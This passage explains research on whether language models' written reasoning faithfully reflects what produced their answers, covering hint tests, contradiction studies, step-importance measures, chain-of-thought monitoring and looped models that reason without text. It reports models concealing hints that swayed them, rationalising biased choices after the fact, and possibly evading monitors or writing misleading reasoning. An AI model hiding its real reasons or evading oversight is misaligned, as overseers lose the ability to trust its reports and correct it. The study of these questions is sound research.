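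Later training can undo what a model learned earlier, so Bacon's advice to form good customs early does not suit models well either. Baines and colleagues found that 164 examples late in training were enough to reverse what a model had learned from a mass of earlier documents. De la Fuente and Conmy found that later training on harmless, unrelated material could erase a model's earlier good conduct while leaving its abilities intact. A developer who has trained a model to behave well therefore needs to retest its conduct after every later stage of training.

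## Does a model's written reasoning show what produced its answer?

Testing a model's conduct shows what it does but not why, so researchers often look for an explanation in its written reasoning, or chain of thought. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and estimated that 244 treated the reasoning as a way to interpret the model. That is justified only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects what produced the answer. People sincerely give false explanations of their choices, as Nisbett and Wilson's stocking shoppers did, and a model may likewise give a fluent but false account of how it reached its answer.

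### Two routes from question to answer

A model writes its reasoning before its answer, but the answer doesn't have to depend on the reasoning. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, distinguish two routes by which something in a question can affect the answer. It can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer, or it can affect the answer directly, because the model still has access to the question when it writes the answer.

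They set three conditions for faithful reasoning, where P is the prompt (everything the model reads before it starts writing), C is the chain of thought and A is the answer.

- The reasoning is sufficient if it leaves little doubt about the answer. In symbols, H(A | C) is low, where H measures uncertainty.
- It is complete if the prompt adds almost nothing to what the reasoning already reveals about the answer. In symbols, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, where I measures the added information.
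- It is necessary if changing the reasoning changes the answer. Only an experiment can establish this, because two texts can look alike when one affected the answer and the other did not.

A model's written reasoning can sound plausible and still omit a factor that influenced its answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from earlier work by Katie Matton and colleagues, who asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. The model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the applicants' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the woman, now the older applicant, 70% of the time. Its explanations often mentioned skills and age, but never sex. It justified choosing the younger woman by her problem-solving skills in one explanation,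 and the older woman by her experience in another.

This reasoning was incomplete because it left out something that affected the choice. It may also have been post hoc, meaning that the choice was fixed before the model wrote its reasons. But reasoning can be incomplete without being post hoc. GPT-3.5 might have favoured women and still have chosen the man if its written comparison of skills had come out strongly in his favour. Its choice would then have depended partly on the reasoning and partly on an unstated preference, much as Juliet's grades may depend on both the essay and the student's race.

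### How the hint test works

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test of completeness in 2023. They added something to the prompt that pointed towards a particular answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their reasoning did not mention it. Researchers now usually run the test in four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
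2. Ask again in a new conversation, with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Have a person or another model judge whether the reasoning acknowledges that the hint influenced the answer.

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 questions with four options each, and the model switches to the hinted option 200 times. If its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 50 of those 200 cases, the raw score is 25%.

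Some of the 200 switches may have nothing to do with the hint, because models do not always answer the same question in the same way. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a correction for this in 2025. Each question has two options that are neither the model's original answer nor the hinted one. Suppose the model switched to these options 80 times in total, or 40 times per option. Those switches happened by chance, since no hint pointed to them. If chance switches are equally likely to land on any option, about 40 of the 200 switches to the hinted option were also due to chance. That leaves about 160 that the hint caused, and a corrected score of 50 out of 160, or 31%. Dividing the raw score of 25% by 0.8, the share of switches that the hint caused, gives the same result. Luo and colleagues also use this correction, and cap the score at 100%.

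The correction fails when the hint gives the correct answer. A model that missed a question the first time may get it right the second time without using the hint, so its chance switches will tend to be toward the correct option, which is also the hinted one. Researchers would then count the model as hiding a hint it never used. *CRoS* (2026) avoids this problem by using only wrong hints, on questions the model answers correctly without them. It also uses open-ended questions, because a model is unlikely to give a particular wrong answer by chance when there are no options to choose from.

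### How often models acknowledge a hint

Chen and colleagues tested models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's only 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on R1 and 11 other models, using 498 exam questions and only wrong hints.

The 12 models, all with published weights, came from nine developers. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and a judge (Claude Sonnet 4) found that the models acknowledged the hint in 70% of those cases. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It varied by type of hint and had little relation to model size.

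| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 54% |
| Data attached to the question give this as the answer | 70% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 78% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the answer key without permission | 79% |

The low figure for the professor matters most in practice because people often include an opinion, their own or an expert's, when they ask a question. If a model's answer follows that opinion but its written reasoning doesn't mention it, the model will seem to have confirmed the opinion independently.

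R1 scored 75% in Young's test, nearly twice Chen's figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge counted more kinds of statement as acknowledgements. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post about a project at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also failed to reproduce Chen's figure for R1. In that project, Claude Opus 4.8 rated R1's reasoning as far more faithful than Chen had reported, but an older judge, Claude 3 Opus, gave the same reasoning a score close to Chen's. Young's two ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave 70% and 83%. Readers can therefore learn little from a single score unless they know the judge and the wording of the hints, though comparisons between models are more useful when both stay the same.

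Anthropic had reported that newer Claude models followed hints too rarely for the test to work. The Redwood project tested 30 models, including ten from Anthropic, and found that all of them still followed some hints. The models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median difference of 34 percentage points. Some of the difference came from the flaw in the correction for chance. When the researchers dropped questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without help, the difference fell to 19 points but remained in all 30 models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely acknowledged them. However, OpenAI shows users only a summary of its models' reasoning, which may have left out some acknowledgements.

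Readers who see only the final answer learn much less than those who also see the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 88% of chains of thought but only 29% of final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that when a model's reasoning acknowledged a misleading hint, the answer left it out 55% of the time. In 12% of cases where a hint had influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it.

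### Is reasoning unfaithful if it leaves out a hint?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A model carries out many calculations at once, so any readable account of them must leave something out. An account that omits the hint can still describe part of what produced the answer.

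To test this, they measured how much of a hint's effect passed through the reasoning. They first had a model answer a question with and without a hint, which gave them two pieces of reasoning. They then combined the questions and the reasoning in new ways and recorded the probability, p, that the model gave to the hinted answer:

- direct effect = p(hinted question, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)
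- indirect effect = p(original question, reasoning written with the hint) − p(original question, original reasoning)

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% when it sees the original question and its original reasoning. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises the probability to 30%, so the direct effect is 20 percentage points. Keeping the original question but using the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint raises it from 10% to 50%, so the indirect effect is 40 points. In this example, the hint affected the answer mainly by changing the model's written reasoning.

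Zaman and Srivastava did this with three small models, using only reasoning that did not mention the hint. When the hint came from a professor, the indirect effect was above zero for every model and every set of questions. The direct effect was generally the larger of the two when the hint was in data attached to the question, and the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the suggested option.

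These results are good evidence that a model's reasoning can affect its answer even when it doesn't disclose the hint. But the reasoning only partly explains why the model chose that answer. The reader sees an argument that influenced the model, but can't tell that the model would have argued for something else without the hint, much as a bribed juror may talk himself into believing the defence.

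Zaman and Srivastava also asked each model the same hinted question many times. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the professor's suggestion was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that the model often leaves the hint out for lack of space. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its attempts has about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16, and a user normally sees one attempt. The models seldom mentioned the hints in attached data and black squares, however often the researchers asked.

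Another approach is to change the answer to fit the explanation. Luo and colleagues have a second model find and remove the facts in a question that the first model's explanation does not use. The first model then answers the shorter question in a new conversation. For example, if GPT-3.5 never mentions sex when explaining its choice of nurse, the second model removes the applicants' sex from the question. In tests with hints, this method raised the correlation between how much a fact affected the answer and how often explanations mentioned it from .27 to .87 in one model and from .34 to .92 in another. The method works only if the second model recognises everything that could reveal the missing fact, and a name or a career break may still reveal an applicant's sex.

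### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Hints are artificial, so they do not show how often reasoning is unfaithful in normal use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether India's Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it argued that places on different continents are not south of one another in any meaningful sense.

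Either argument alone might convince a reader, but together they suggest that the model leaned towards "no" and found a reason for it. In other cases, a model gave the same film different release dates, depending on which date supported its answer.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models from major developers on 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, asking each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if a model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors fit a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" to that kind of question.

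| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 0.04% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did very well here but acknowledged only a quarter of the hints in Chen's test. The two results are compatible because the hint test counts only cases where a hint changed the answer, whereas this percentage covers all the pairs, including the many that a model answers correctly without trouble. A low percentage means that this kind of contradiction is rare, but the reasoning may still be incomplete in other cases.

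A contradiction does not prove that the model settled on its answer first. Reversing a question may lead the model to recall different facts and so give a different answer. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is only part of the explanation, because they could partly detect the leaning in the model's internal activity before it began to reason. They describe their evidence about the cause as preliminary.

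### Which written steps matter?

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by interfering with that reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer at once. If the answer is the same after two sentences as after twenty, the other eighteen were probably post hoc. They can still be accurate, just as someone who has done a sum in their head can write out the working correctly afterwards.

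Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that Google's Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its written reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. If the model then reached a wrong answer, they concluded that the written steps constrained what followed.

| Type of question | Correct answers without interference | Altered step led to a wrong answer |
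|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | 87% | 4% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 75% | 22% |
| Difficult reasoning puzzles | 58% | 41% |

The three rows are not fully comparable, because Jia and Mu changed numbers or operations in the mathematics problems but inserted false statements into the others. They therefore ran two more tests. False statements in the mathematics problems led to a wrong answer only 6.5% of the time, while wrong numbers in harder arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time. Difficulty seems to matter much more than the type of error.

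Reasoning on easy problems may still affect the answer even when the model ignores one altered step. The model may use the correct steps before it, or work the answer out again from the question. On hard questions, a confident false statement may sway a model that was already unsure, even if its own reasoning had little influence on its original answer. The experiment is most informative about what happens when a model continues from a mistake, such as one passed on by another model.

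Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of steps without changing any of them. They had a model finish its reasoning 50 times from each point and counted how often it reached its original answer:

importance of a step = chance of the original answer after the step − chance before it

Two steps in one geometry solution looked almost the same because each raised the possibility that the model had made an error. One had no effect. The other led the model to find a wrong sign in a point's position and increased the chance of its final answer from about 52% to 94%, an importance of 0.42.

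In a small model that was not using extended reasoning, only about 2% of steps changed the chance of the answer by more than ten percentage points. Such steps were more common on hard problems, which agrees with Jia and Mu's result. The model may still need the other steps. If it would almost always write some version of a necessary step, that step doesn't change the forecast of the answer and scores zero.

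Other models were poor at finding the important steps by reading the text. Training helped them find these steps in reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, but helped much less when the answer was right. So a reader may follow every line of a correct solution and still misjudge which lines mattered.

Du and colleagues also gave a small model 100 moral questions from a collection of real disputes. At least one important step appeared in 58% of its responses without a hint but only 15% with one, because the hint usually made the answer close to certain from the start. When it did, even a sentence that mentioned the hint may have had no effect on the answer, but the hint test would still count that sentence in the model's favour.

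### When a model needs to write things down

Most hints in these tests are very easy to use. A model can follow "the answer is A" without any written working, so its reasoning may not need to include the hint. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) examines what happens when the model has to work the hint out.

METR gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues to the answers. One clue was an email exchange that gave the answer as four more than the solution to a riddle about a donkey eating pasta. The problems were not multiple choice, so a model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue. In 21,272 runs with clues that a model could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed its work on it.

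METR used a looser standard than Chen and colleagues. Reasoning passed if it showed the main steps of working out the clue, even if the model claimed that the numbers had come to it in a dream. Models often failed the stricter standard, which required them to say that they were using a clue, even when the clue was hard. METR argues that a monitor, meaning a person or program that checks reasoning for misconduct, needs only enough information to notice what the model is doing.

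To test this, METR had OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning without seeing the clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue and 96.2% of those in which a model had solved the problem itself. It did almost as well with easy clues that the reasoning did not mention, probably because an answer that appears without a solution looks suspicious.

False alarms could be a problem in real use. If a model cheated in 100 runs out of 100,000, a monitor this accurate would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 3,800 honest runs. METR also had to use an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them. A model that acts without such prompting might write out its reasoning differently.

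Scott Emmons and colleagues made a similar argument in 2025, finding that models struggle to evade a monitor when the task requires them to reason in writing. Complicated misconduct, such as sabotaging a project over several days without being caught, would probably require written reasoning. A model would not need to write out its reasoning to favor one job applicant, so monitoring is much less likely to reveal bias of the kind GPT-3.5 showed.

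A model could still defeat a monitor by writing misleading reasoning on purpose. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that models often fail to control their chain of thought as instructed, even when they can control their final answer. This is reassuring about the models OpenAI tested, but later training might make models better at it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that a model's need for written reasoning is not enough to make monitoring reliable.

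### Comparing words with internal activity

Researchers can sometimes check a model's explanation against the calculations inside it. In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of calculations estimated the size of the sum, another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

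The model had probably learned to explain addition from texts that people wrote, and developed its own way of adding because that helped it predict numbers. Its explanation described a correct method, but not the one it had used. Bacon's division between speech and deeds fits this case unusually well because the explanation and the method had different sources. However, the model gave the explanation after it had answered, and had not used it as a chain of thought to reach the answer.

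The same team also gave the model a calculation that it could not do internally, and suggested an answer. The model's written reasoning included an intermediate result that would lead to the suggested answer, and its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from that answer to get the result. This is direct evidence of post hoc reasoning, which researchers can only infer from the behavioural tests. But as Jia and Mu point out, tracing a model's calculations takes a lot of work and covers only individual examples, so it cannot show how common such reasoning is.

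In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can detect anything about their own internal activity. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity associated with a particular concept, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported one and named the concept about 20% of the time. It almost never reported one when Lindsey had added nothing. The text of the conversation contained no clue to the concept, so the correct reports must have drawn on the model's internal activity.

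In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the word was intentional. The model usually called it a mistake. When Lindsey also added the matching concept to the model's earlier internal activity, the model more often called the word intentional and gave a reason for it. People in the choice-blindness experiments similarly defended faces they had not chosen. But the model's answer also had a relevant basis, since it depended on whether the earlier activity matched the word.

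These experiments show that models have some access to their own states, at least in artificial conditions. But this ability works about one time in five, which is too unreliable for checking an explanation. Noticing a concept is also much simpler than knowing how several influences combined to produce a decision.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

The argument that hard tasks force a model to reason in writing depends on how the model works. A standard language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each word or part of a word. For a longer calculation, it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. A recurrent or "looped" model can instead run the same internal steps several times before it writes anything. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes early models that kept their reasoning in internal numerical form, which avoids losing detail when every step is turned into words.

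In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used such a technique, reportedly called "recurrent depth" (*New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI’s Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts*, it-daily, 2026). In Fortune, Kahn (2026) describes the concern that people may no longer be able to follow what AI agents are reasoning about. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models. He was more worried that OpenAI could greatly increase the hidden calculation in later models.

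OpenAI disputes the report, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). TNW (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He also told journalists that he expected models' reasoning to keep getting harder to monitor. TNW adds that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight, and that OpenAI calls this an open research priority. OpenAI has not confirmed that hidden reasoning was the cause.

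*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) cites a September experiment in which deeply recurrent models were less reliably monitorable than ordinary ones in one setting. METR's method could show how far the problem extends. If a recurrent model can solve the riddle about the donkey without writing anything down, a monitor can no longer rely on its chain of thought to show how it reached the answer.
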